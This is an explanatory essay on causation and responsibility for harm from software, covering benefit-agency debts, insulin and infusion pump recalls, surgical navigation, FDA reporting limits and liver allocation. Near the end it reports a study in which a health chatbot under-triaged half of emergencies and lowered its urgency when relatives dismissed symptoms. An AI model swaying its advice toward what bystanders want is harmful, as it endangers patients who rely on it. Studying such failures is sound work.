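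The false debt is harder to classify. An agency's software may calculate the debt, print the letter and deduct the money without any employee taking part, as automatically as a pump delivers a dose. But the harm comes later, for example when the claimant stops buying medicine to make the repayments. The software does not control that outcome the way a pump controls a dose, but nor is it the claimant's free choice in the way that a cut is the surgeon's, since the debt may have left the claimant without a good option.

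For judging software, the most useful definition of direct harm is an injury that a system's output causes through equipment the system controls, with no human decision in between. An injury is indirect if it happens only through a later decision, a loss of help or a person's response. This distinction helps in choosing safeguards. If a pump can deliver a fatal dose before anyone can react, the equipment itself needs a safeguard, such as a dose limit. If a radiologist sees the output first, training or a second reader may also work.

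### Direct and indirect effects in causal analysis

Statisticians use "direct" and "indirect" differently. They pick an intermediate step, called a mediator, and ask how much of a cause's effect passes through it. That part is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. For example, if a hospital bedside alarm calls a nurse and the mediator is the nurse's visit, the alarm's indirect effect is the treatment the nurse gives, while its direct effect includes the sleep the patient loses because of the noise.

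An effect is direct only relative to a particular mediator. When a fault in a radiation machine kills a patient, its effect is almost entirely direct if the mediator is a clinician's choice, but almost entirely indirect if the mediator is damage to the patient's tissue. A false debt can harm someone through lost income and through the distress of receiving a letter demanding payment. If the mediator is income, the distress is part of the direct effect, even though no equipment has touched anyone.

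Here is an example with invented figures. Ten thousand patients arrive at a hospital with a condition that needs treatment, and software advises a clinician whether to treat each of them or send them home. When the output is correct, the clinician still sends 10% of them home. When it is wrong, the clinician sends 40% home. Of those treated, 1% die, and of those sent home, 11% die. Assume that these two death rates stay the same whichever output the clinician saw. The overall risk of death is then

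correct output: 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 11% = 2%

wrong output: 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 11% = 5%.

To divide this increase into direct and indirect effects, let R(output, choice) be the risk of death for a given output and pattern of choices by the clinician. The total effect is the difference in risk between a wrong output and a correct one, with the clinician's choices following from each. The direct effect is the change in risk when the output goes from correct to wrong but the clinician's choices stay as they would have been after a correct output. The indirect effect is the change in risk when the output stays wrong and the choices change from those that would follow a correct output to those that follow a wrong one.

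| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Total | R(wrong, choices after wrong) − R(correct, choices after correct) | 5% − 2% = 3 points |
| Direct | R(wrong, choices after correct) − R(correct, choices after correct) | 2% − 2% = 0 points |
| Indirect | R(wrong, choices after wrong) − R(wrong, choices after correct) | 5% − 2% = 3 points |

The direct effect is zero because a wrong message on a screen does nothing to a patient whose clinician ignores it. The total effect is still a rise of three percentage points in the risk of death, so if the output were wrong for all 10,000 patients, 500 would be expected to die instead of 200. An advocate for the manufacturer could truthfully say that the software had no direct effect on anyone's death, even though its errors had indirectly caused the 300 additional deaths.

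If a second clinician corrected every choice that the wrong output had changed, the risk would return to 2% without any change to the software. For a machine with a large direct effect, correcting the clinician's choices would leave the direct harm in place.

### Why data often give only a range

Averages can hide harm to individuals, because a change that kills some patients may save others. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) therefore study the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off, and split that share by how the treatment causes the harm. In one of their examples, a new drug can harm patients directly or through its toxicity. The harm is direct if a patient would do worse on the drug even with toxicity held at the level it would have had under standard care. It is indirect if the change in toxicity makes the patient worse off.

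When statisticians define direct and indirect effects as in the table above, the average effects add up to the average total effect, but the shares of people harmed by each pathway don't necessarily add up to the share harmed overall. Yan and colleagues imagine two groups of equal size. In one group, the direct pathway makes everyone worse off and the indirect pathway offsets the harm. In the other, the roles are reversed. Each pathway harms half the population, but nobody ends up worse off overall.

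Even the total share of people harmed is usually impossible to measure exactly. Suppose researchers ran a perfect randomised trial of the hospital software, with correct outputs for one group of 10,000 similar patients and wrong outputs for another. They would see about 200 deaths in the first group and 500 in the second, but not what would have happened to each patient with the other output.

The 200 patients in every 10,000 who die after a correct output might all have died after a wrong one too, in which case the wrong output kills 300 people and saves nobody. Or all 200 might have survived after a wrong output, perhaps because the clinician would have sent them home and spared them a fatal complication of surgery. The wrong output then kills 500 people and saves 200. Both possibilities fit the trial's results, so the number of people killed could be anywhere from 300 to 500. Yan and colleagues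 calculate such ranges, known as Makarov bounds, which are the narrowest that the separate results for the two groups allow.

More information about the patients can narrow the range. If the trial showed that a wrong output led to 50 fewer deaths among patients with weak hearts, it must have led to 350 more among everyone else. The minimum number killed would then rise from 300 to 350. Larger trials would make the estimated death rates more precise but would not by themselves remove this kind of uncertainty.

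Separating direct from indirect harm is even harder. The direct effect depends on what would happen if the output were wrong but the clinician made the same choice as with a correct output. No trial can observe this for a patient if the wrong output would have changed the clinician's choice. Researchers have to estimate it from other patients, but randomising the software's output doesn't randomise the clinicians' choices. Clinicians tend to send home the patients who look well, so a simple comparison would make being sent home look safer than it is.

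Yan and colleagues assume that patients' recorded characteristics account for any such difference. This may be reasonable when the records are detailed, but if clinicians often act on something unrecorded, such as how pale a patient looks, even the calculated range may be wrong. The problem is much worse for a benefits agency that has no trial and knows little about its claimants' health.

### Severity and probability

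Directness describes how an output leads to harm, not how severe or likely the harm is. A pump that gives slightly too much insulin affects the wearer directly, but may only make them hungry. The harm from a missed cancer is indirect but can be fatal. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its medical device rules treat a death as less serious because it was caused indirectly.

Each additional step in a pathway gives someone a chance to prevent the harm, but how much safer this makes the pathway depends on how often anyone does. A reviewer who approves nearly everything adds little protection. If a wrong output has to pass through three steps to cause harm, and gets through each one 90% of the time, the harm still occurs in about 73% of cases. A direct pathway is much less dangerous than this if its single step lets a wrong output cause harm only 1% of the time.

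Because indirect harm depends on other conditions, it is also less likely to happen to any one person. Most people who receive a false debt demand have savings or someone to help them. But an agency that sends enough false demands should expect to endanger some recipients, even if it cannot know in advance which ones.

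## Refusing help, withdrawing help and causing death

When a benefits office refuses a claim and the claimant dies of hunger, an official might say that hunger killed the claimant and the office only failed to prevent the death. An insurer might say the same about a patient who dies of a cancer it would not pay to treat. This defence assumes that failing to prevent a death is different from causing one, and less serious. The but-for test doesn't answer it, since a death can depend on a refusal to help as much as on a push off a cliff.

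### Doing and allowing harm

The modern debate began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot wrote that there is surely something wrong with us for letting people in distant countries starve, as most of us do, but that it would be nonsense to equate this with sending them poisoned food. She explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them, which are usually less strict. On her account, doctors may refuse one patient a massive dose of a scarce drug in order to save five others who each need a fifth of it, but they may not kill one patient to make a serum for five.

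Foot thought of harm as the end of a sequence of events. People do harm when they start the sequence or, as she later added, keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm when they could stop a sequence already under way but don't, or when they remove an obstacle that was holding it back.

This excuses the official less than it seems to. Foot noted that a man who lets his child starve may be as guilty of murder as one who poisons his child, because a parent's duty to feed their child is so strict. A benefits agency has a legal duty to pay people who qualify, so it is closer to the parent than to a stranger who ignores a famine appeal.

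James Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, went further and argued that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. In his best-known example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied that it takes stronger reasons to justify killing someone than not saving them, but that the two can be equally bad when there is no good reason for either.

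Quinn's reply seems right, and it matters for welfare decisions. A limited budget may justify an agency in not helping everyone who would benefit, but it doesn't justify refusing an eligible applicant because a program misread their payslip.

### Three ways of not helping

Foot's categories work less well when somebody actively takes help away. *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (Jeff McMahan, 1993) examines such cases. In one, a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has placed below. McMahan says that if the person's enemy moves the net, the enemy kills them, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter only lets the first person die.

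In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Fiona Woollard sets out the rule behind these verdicts. Removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person removing it also provided it, and the protection either needs more from them to keep working or has not started to work yet.

The simplest case is an agency refusing a new claim. The agency has never paid the claimant and did not cause their poverty, so it allows the harm. Allowing it may still be a serious wrong, as it is for the parent.

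A stopped benefit resembles the firefighter's net in that the agency provided the payments and has to find new money every month. In a similar example from McMahan, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give 10% of his income to save lives in a poor village. He phones to cancel the gift, and seems only to let the villagers die. The villagers had no right to his money, whereas a claimant who qualifies for a benefit has a right to it. Woollard argues that someone who removes a barrier belonging to the victim does harm, because the barrier would have held without any contribution from the person who removed it.

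So a lot depends on who owns a benefit before the agency pays it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court suggested that welfare entitlements are more like "property" than a "gratuity", and required a hearing before officials cut them off. If that is right, wrongly stopping a benefit is closer to taking the victim's own net than to moving one's own. Collecting a false debt from someone's wages is a clearer case, because the agency takes money the person already has.

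When an insurer blocks care that a doctor has ordered, the hospital is offering the help. An insurer that could forbid the treatment would resemble the enemy who moves the firefighter's net. Usually the insurer only declines to pay, and the hospital then decides not to treat the patient for free. That looks more like refusing one's own help, except that the patient has paid premiums for it. Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category, "preventing people from being saved". He thinks this is normally no worse than letting someone die, but is worse when the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who withholds them. If the policy covers the treatment, the insurer is arguably withholding something the patient has already bought.

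Persson and Savulescu, in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), object that appealing to ownership brings moral judgement into a definition that should be neutral. If we call a withdrawal "letting die" because the person had a right to withdraw, we can't use that label to show that withdrawing was permissible. They propose that we let something happen only when we leave things as they would have been had we made no decision. By that standard, doctors who remove a feeding tube cause the patient's death, even if they are right to remove it. The Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, took the opposite view in 1993, when they allowed doctors to withdraw feeding from Tony Bland, a man in a persistent vegetative state.

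The objection is good, but their definition has an odd result for automated payments. If software pays a benefit every month until someone stops it, stopping it counts as causing harm, but if the award expires each month unless someone renews it, not renewing it counts only as letting harm happen. An agency could switch between the two by changing a default setting, and the harm to the claimant would be the same. This wouldn't trouble Persson and Savulescu, who think the distinction has no moral importance.

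People's intuitions about these cases are also easy to sway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were saving 200 people for certain or taking a gamble with the same average result, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% chose it when the researchers described it as 400 people dying. Similarly, a refused claim may seem like a missed gain and a stopped benefit like a loss, even if both leave the claimant with nothing. Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral views affect whether they class something as doing or allowing harm, so somebody may call a benefit cut killing because they think it is cruel.

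McMahan himself doubted that the way someone brings about a death could matter more than the whole life lost. In judging a benefits system, it is probably more useful to ask what the agency owed the claimant and what it could have known than whether it "did" or "allowed" the harm.

An agency that discovers its own software is sending out false debt notices can't treat stopping it as one good cause among many. Hanna discusses a similar case, in which someone poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. If they can either give the warning or save five strangers from drowning, but not both, it seems that they must give the warning.

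### Causation by removing a safeguard

The official's defence also assumes that taking away protection doesn't cause anything. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that many guns work by removing a barrier. Pulling the trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring. The spring supplies the force that starts the firing, but the shooter still causes the victim's death rather than merely failing to prevent it.

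A benefit payment can prevent harm in much the same way. Suppose a program wrongly records a woman's savings as over £16,000 and stops her Universal Credit. Her prepaid electricity runs out, the insulin in her fridge spoils, and she becomes dangerously ill. The program removed the payment that had been preventing this harm, but it did not start any of the physical processes that made her ill.

Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* offers a way to describe the disagreement by distinguishing dependence from production. The but-for test checks for dependence, whereas one event produces another if it helps bring it about. In an example of Hall's that De Vreese and Weber discuss, Suzy flies a bomber to its target while Billy escorts her in a fighter and shoots down an enemy who would have stopped her. The bombing depends on Billy, but he does nothing to produce it. Similarly, the woman's illness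 depends on the stopped payment, but diabetes produces it.

Philosophers call cases like Billy's double prevention, because he prevents something that would have prevented the bombing. They disagree about whether it is a kind of causation. Skow (2023) argues in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* that the usual arguments against counting it as causation only work for some cases. Schaffer's gun makes it hard to exclude double prevention altogether, because doing so would mean many shooters don't cause their victims' deaths.

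### Absences as causes

A stopped payment harms people through things that don't happen, such as meals they don't eat. The case for treating such absences as causes is strong. Houseplants die because their owner doesn't water them, and they would have lived if the owner had. Doctors routinely explain deaths by a lack of oxygen or treatment. If absences could never be causes, it would be wrong to say that a lack of food kills people in a famine.

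The usual objection is that this counts far too many things as causes. The houseplants would also have lived if the King had watered them. A claimant who starves would have lived if a neighbour, a supermarket or a rich stranger abroad had sent food. If the agency's failure to pay caused the death, it seems that their failures to send food did too.

One reply is to count an omission as a cause only if somebody was supposed to act. This includes the agency and excludes the millionaire. But it also has the awkward implication that if parliament abolished the benefit, so that nobody was supposed to pay it, the lack of payment would no longer cause deaths, even if claimants starved exactly as before.

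It is better to accept that a death has a great many causes and to use people's duties to decide whom to hold responsible. A researcher can then test whether a policy causes deaths by comparing deaths with and without the payment, and doesn't first have to decide whether the claimants deserved it.

### The argument from a later choice

A more promising defence is that somebody else made the final decision. A doctor signed the refusal, or the patient didn't appeal. The argument goes like this:

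1. Someone who makes a free and informed choice is responsible for what results from it.
2. If that person is responsible for a death, people who contributed earlier are not.
3. Between the adverse decision and the death, a doctor, patient or claimant made a free and informed choice.
4. So whoever made the adverse decision is not responsible for the death.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise has a familiar version in law. According to *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023), the law traces an injury back through its causes until someone absorbs the responsibility. The remoteness of the first cause therefore doesn't break the chain. But one person's responsibility doesn't remove another's. If two people plan a robbery and only one enters the bank, both are guilty.

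A doctor who reviews an insurer's automated refusals may approve a wrong one. If she has a minute for the case and sees only the program's summary, her choice is not informed, so the third premise fails. If she reads the whole file and agrees with the refusal, she shares responsibility for it, but the insurer is still responsible because it chose the software and arranged the review.

She may also simply have failed to step in. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (Stark, 2025) examines the legal theorist Andrew Simester's view that one person's failure to prevent an outcome cannot relieve another of causal responsibility for it. Stark thinks Simester needs to explain more fully why the law should treat omissions as causes. Still, Simester's conclusion is plausible here, because otherwise an organisation could escape responsibility for its errors by hiring someone who fails to catch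 them.

The same reasoning applies to a patient who gives up an appeal, since this is also a failure to prevent harm that someone else set in motion. A patient who gives up because they are too ill to gather the evidence, or because the refusal letter didn't explain how to appeal, hasn't made a free and informed choice. The insurer has a better defence if the patient knew that a short phone call would probably reverse the refusal and decided not to make it.

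The argument is weakest for a suicide after a false debt. Suicide usually has several interacting causes, which may include illness, isolation and money trouble, and timing alone doesn't show that a debt contributed. But if it did, the person may have been too unwell or distressed to choose freely. They may also have believed they owed the money, in which case the agency had misinformed them. This doesn't make the debt the only cause, or suicide a predictable response to debt in any one person.

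### Intervening acts and foreseeability in court

An intervening act is a later event that may break the chain of causation. In criminal law, a person's free choice can break the chain even if it was entirely foreseeable. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had supplied heroin to an adult who injected it and died. The supplier knew what the heroin was for, but the other man had freely chosen to take it.

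Poor medical care rarely breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Cheshire* (1991), a man who had been shot died from a complication of his treatment after his wounds had stopped threatening his life. The Court of Appeal upheld the gunman's murder conviction, even though the doctors had failed to recognise the complication.

In claims for compensation, courts give more weight to whether the later act was foreseeable and reasonable. In *McKew v Holland & Hannen & Cubitts* (1969), a man whose leg sometimes gave way after an accident at work went down a steep staircase with no handrail, without help, and was hurt again. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable for the second injury because he had acted so unreasonably. By this standard, an exhausted patient who gives up an appeal would probably not break the chain of causation.

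In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a man who had developed severe depression after an accident at its factory. The judges reasoned that his illness had impaired his ability to choose freely, so his suicide didn't break the chain of causation between the accident and his death. A court could reason similarly about a suicide that followed a false debt, but the family would need evidence that the debt had contributed to such an illness.

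Two Californian cases deal with payers who cut short a hospital stay. In *Wickline v. State* (1986), a public insurance programme approved four extra days in hospital instead of the eight a doctor had requested, and the patient later lost a leg. The appeal court found the programme not liable, because her doctors had decided to discharge her and hadn't protested. In *Wilson v. Blue Cross* (1990), a patient died by suicide after a private insurer stopped paying for his psychiatric stay. Another appeal panel refused to treat the doctor's discharge decision as a complete defence. It ruled that a jury could consider whether the refusal to pay had been a substantial factor in the death.

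A family can lose a negligence claim even if everyone agrees that a benefit decision contributed to a death, because the court may find that the official owed no duty of care. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, a case from the 1980s, the English Court of Appeal held that an officer who decided a claim for unemployment benefit owed the claimant no such duty, partly because the claimant could appeal.

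### Causing a death and being to blame

Causing a death doesn't always make someone blameworthy. Carolina Sartorio observes in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* that we cause many things we could not have foreseen. A programmer whose code stops a payment because of a hardware fault they could not have detected may have helped to cause a death without doing anything wrong. A manager who knew about the fault and left the program running may well be to blame.

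More controversially, Sartorio argues that people can be responsible for things they didn't cause. In her example, two people must each press a button to prevent an explosion at a chemical plant, and neither does. She argues that neither person's failure caused the explosion, since pressing one button wouldn't have prevented it, but that both are responsible. The same could happen when an agency requires two officers to object before it cancels a wrong decision. If both approve it without reading the file, neither is excused by the fact that one objection would have made no difference.

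## Medical software that treats or advises

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take in sugar from the blood. Without enough insulin, acids build up in their blood over hours or days and can kill them. Too much can lower their blood sugar so far that they pass out, have a seizure or die. An automated insulin pump has to avoid both dangers and chooses doses without a human decision, so its errors are among the most direct ways software can harm patients in everyday medicine.

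### How a false reading leads to an overdose

An automated insulin pump typically repeats these steps every five minutes:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where changes lag several minutes behind the blood.
2. Software converts the sensor's signal into an estimated glucose level and projects where the level is heading.
3. Software compares the estimate with a target, allows for earlier insulin that is still working, and calculates a dose.
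4. The pump delivers the dose through a thin tube under the skin.

The insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. Nobody can remove it from the body, so treating an overdose means raising the person's blood sugar.

A simplified version of the calculation is

dose = (estimated level − target level) ÷ sensitivity − insulin still working,

where sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers the wearer's glucose.

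Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman's target blood glucose is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50, and no earlier insulin is still working. Her true level is 140, but the sensor reads 200. The software calculates a dose of (200 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.8 units, when she needs 0.6. Her glucose falls by 90 to about 50, which is low enough to confuse her. If the sensor still reads 60 too high, it shows a healthy 110 and the low-glucose alarm doesn't sound. The system will keep her near 50 for as long as the error lasts. Manufacturers limit the size of automatic doses, but the best protection is a measurement that doesn't depend on the sensor, such as a finger-prick test.

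In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, disclosed an insulin overdose in a patient who had combined devices that were not designed to work together. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, an unapproved monitor used an unauthorised algorithm to convert an authorised sensor's signal into glucose values. It repeatedly sent false high readings to an unauthorised dosing device, which gave too much insulin. The patient needed medical treatment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019), it was unclear whether inaccurate glucose values or a software malfunction caused the overdose.

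### Recalls of insulin pumps and sensors

Authorised devices can have faults too. In the United States, a "recall" can mean a software update or new instructions as well as the removal of a product. The FDA puts a recall in Class I if the fault has a reasonable chance of causing serious injury or death, and in Class II if any harm would probably be temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote.

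Two software faults could have made Tandem Diabetes Care insulin pumps deliver too much insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes the first. If a pump lost contact with its sensor while the wearer's glucose was high, the software misjudged the trend across the gap and could give too much or too little insulin. That recall covered 63 pumps. The second fault could trigger an unexpected automatic dose in pumps paired with a particular sensor. It affected 122,958 devices, according to RegDataLab (2025), a website that republishes FDA records. The FDA classifies recalls by the danger to each user, so it put the smaller recall in the more serious Class I and the larger one in Class II.

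Most of the injuries reported in recent recalls involved too little insulin. In 2024 Tandem recalled a phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery through Bluetooth. At least 224 people reported complications, according to Popular Science's *FDA issues recall for diabetes app after over 200 reported injuries*. In March 2026 the FDA recorded a fault in Beta Bionics pumps. A delayed sensor reading could stop the pump from correcting high or low glucose until the wearer entered a blood test result or replaced the sensor.

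A safety feature can cause harm in an insulin pump because the pump, unlike a radiation machine, can't safely stay off for long. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* explains that Tandem's Mobi pump has a small motor that vibrates to alert the wearer. The pump's software could wrongly detect a fault in this motor and stop delivering insulin, and MedTech Dive reports that Tandem linked four serious injuries to the problem. In a later, much larger Mobi recall, some pumps raised false alarms about a blocked tube and suspended insulin until the wearer responded, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The FDA didn't say in its announcement whether software was at fault.

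The recall with the most reported deaths seems to have involved hardware. Some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave readings that were too low, so people might eat too much sugar or skip insulin they needed. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company blamed a manufacturing problem, that about 3 million of the sensors had gone to American users, and that all seven deaths occurred outside the United States. These figures therefore can't be used to calculate a death rate. Even dosing software that worked perfectly would be dangerous with these sensors, because it would calculate doses from false readings.

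### Infusion pumps and radiotherapy

Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids into a vein at a rate set by a clinician. A fault that changes the rate can directly harm the patient. An overdose of a sedative can stop the patient's breathing, and interrupting a drug that maintains blood pressure can be just as dangerous.

In February 2020 the American company BD recalled 774,000 Alaris pumps because of software and system errors that could delay, interrupt, slow or speed up an infusion. MedTech Dive reported 55 injuries and one death. On Ivenix pumps, merely entering a rate with two leading zeros could freeze the interface, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags critical software issue in infusion pumps*. MedTech Dive reports two serious injuries tied to the Ivenix recall, which also covered a second fault.

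Baxter's Novum IQ infusion pump may deliver too little of a drug, or none, if a nurse more than doubles the flow rate. Staff can also load the tubing incorrectly. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* records 79 serious injuries and two deaths by June 27, 2025. The FDA does not attribute the problem to software, so a count of all deaths involving computerised pumps would include these two and overstate the number caused by software.

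Unlike the Therac-25, which overdosed patients directly, radiotherapy planning software can cause overdoses indirectly by miscalculating how long to leave the beam on. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes one such accident. Staff at a cancer hospital entered several shielding blocks into the program as if they were a single block. The program accepted the entry and calculated treatment times about twice as long as they should have been. Nobody checked the results by hand, and 28 patients received overdoses. The agency's experts attributed at least five deaths to the radiation.

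### The TruDi surgical navigation system

Surgical navigation software shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's body. The Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Acclarent had sold TruDi, a navigation system for sinus operations, for about three years when it announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, but none of the reports had been confirmed.

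Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Spinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. One of them had her operation in June 2022. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain, and more than a year afterwards she still struggled to walk without a brace.

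Both stroke patients sued in Texas. One suit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before Acclarent added AI. It also alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and rushed it to market despite a warning from the surgeon. Reuters could not verify the allegations, including whether the surgeon gave the warning.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. The lawsuits were still under way when Reuters published its investigation.

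There were eight reports in about three years before the change and at least 100 in about four years after it, so the yearly number became roughly nine times higher. That increase is a good reason to investigate, but it has several possible explanations. Surgeons may have used TruDi much more often, or become more willing to report problems. Acclarent described the AI as identifying the patient's anatomy and finding the shortest safe path between two points, whereas most of the injury reports concerned the position of instruments, which a fault in the older tracking technology might explain. The two strokes are also not independent evidence, because the same surgeon performed both operations, according to the lawsuits.

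To find out whether the AI caused the strokes, an expert would need the system's logs and scans from each operation. They could then check whether the displayed position was wrong, which part of the software caused the error, and whether the surgeon would have avoided the artery with a correct display.

### What reports to the FDA can't show

The FDA keeps reports about medical devices in a public database, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths and injuries, and anyone else may submit a report. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI products. About 115 of them mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may include AI faults that the reporter didn't recognise, as well as faults unrelated to AI, such as a broken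 cable.

Reports to the FDA are allegations, often with too little detail to test. The FDA also removes trade secrets before publishing them. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event and no harm to any patient, but it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. Another report, which was anonymous, blamed a hospital's insulin-dosing software for a death, but it gave no details and the manufacturer could not confirm the event.

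We can't calculate a rate from the database either, because it doesn't record how often people use a device. Suppose surgeons had used TruDi in 2,000 operations before the change and 25,000 after it. Eight reports before and 100 after would then give the same rate, 4 per 1,000 operations. If they had used it in 2,000 operations in each period, the rate would have risen from 4 to 50 per 1,000. We can't tell from the reports alone which of these is closer to the truth.

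The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of incidents. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of the same incident, while many incidents are never reported, especially when nobody realises that the software was involved. A surgeon is likely to notice a punctured artery during the operation, but a radiologist who misses a tumour may never learn of it. MAUDE is therefore likely to be worst at recording the indirect harm that advisory software can cause. Cohen (2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices and likewise concluded that the system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

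### Studies of AI device recalls

Recalls are somewhat better evidence than individual reports, because a company has looked at the problem and decided to act. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 AI devices from FDA authorisation until their first recall or the end of August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, after a median of 458 days.

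The researchers expected more recalls among devices that lacked clinical evidence. They estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies. But the 95% credible interval, which probably contains the true figure given the model and data, ran from 0.84 to 3.52. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the result is compatible with no effect or even slightly fewer recalls. The study's conclusion that missing information was associated with a higher chance of recall is stronger than this result justifies. The evidence that devices with reports of incorrect use had more recalls was only a little firmer, with an estimate of 3.33 and an interval from 0.97 to 10.71.

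Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale counted 182 individual recalls involving 60 AI devices. According to Reuters, 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices that the FDA authorised under similar rules. This suggests that some faults that better testing might have caught reached patients. However, companies may also watch new AI products more closely, or find software easier to recall because they can often correct it with an update.

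Neither study measured how many patients were hurt. A recall may fix a fault before it injures anyone, and a device may miss cancers for years without being recalled.

### From a missed diagnosis to delayed treatment

Suppose a man with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray that shows a small tumour. The software that checks the image gives it a low score and marks nothing. The radiologist may still see the tumour, although experiments suggest that clinicians sometimes rely too much on such software. If she misses it, she reports a normal X-ray, and his GP treats him for bronchitis instead of ordering a CT scan. Months later he coughs up blood. A second X-ray shows the tumour, but by then it may have spread too far for surgery.

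If a patient dies after a software error, even an investigator with the patient's full records may be unable to apply the but-for test, which asks whether the patient would have died without the error. One report to the FDA describes a patient who died after a heart ultrasound failed to detect a leaking valve. The operator had used their own image settings instead of the manufacturer's, and treatment was delayed. The effect of the delay on the patient's chances of survival is unknown.

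Software can delay a diagnosis even when no doctor trusts it. Some hospitals use it to sort the queue of scans so that radiologists read the suspicious ones first. A scan the software wrongly scores as normal then waits longer than it would if radiologists read scans in order of arrival, and newly flagged scans may keep moving ahead of it. An extra day or two probably makes little difference to a patient with a lung tumour, but it could kill one with bleeding in the brain.

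### Chatbots and medical emergencies

When people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, there may be no clinician to catch a mistake. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested a health tool that OpenAI had launched that January. Doctors wrote 60 descriptions of patients. The researchers varied details such as the patient's sex and what relatives thought of the symptoms, and collected 960 responses from the tool.

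In 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised well-known emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to change its recommendation, usually to less urgent care, when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the tool. The objection is reasonable, because in a longer conversation a chatbot can ask about symptoms that the user forgot to mention.

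But real conversations can also make the results worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Three language models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right care less than 45% of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever other sources they liked. Some users left out important symptoms, and others didn't follow good advice.

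The British study tested models from 2024. Companies have since released much more capable ones, which probably know more medicine and may ask better questions. Neither study followed real patients, so neither shows how many people with an emergency stayed at home or went to hospital because of a chatbot.

### The liver-transplant score and younger patients

Some software decides who gets a scarce treatment. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in Britain, has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to allocate many donated livers. It estimates how long a patient would live over the next five years with the transplant and without it, and the difference is the score. The patient with the highest score normally gets the first offer.

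The five-year limit can put younger patients at a disadvantage. Here is an example with invented figures.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected years alive in the next five, with the transplant | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Expected years alive in the next five, without it | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Score, in years | 1.3 | 2.3 |
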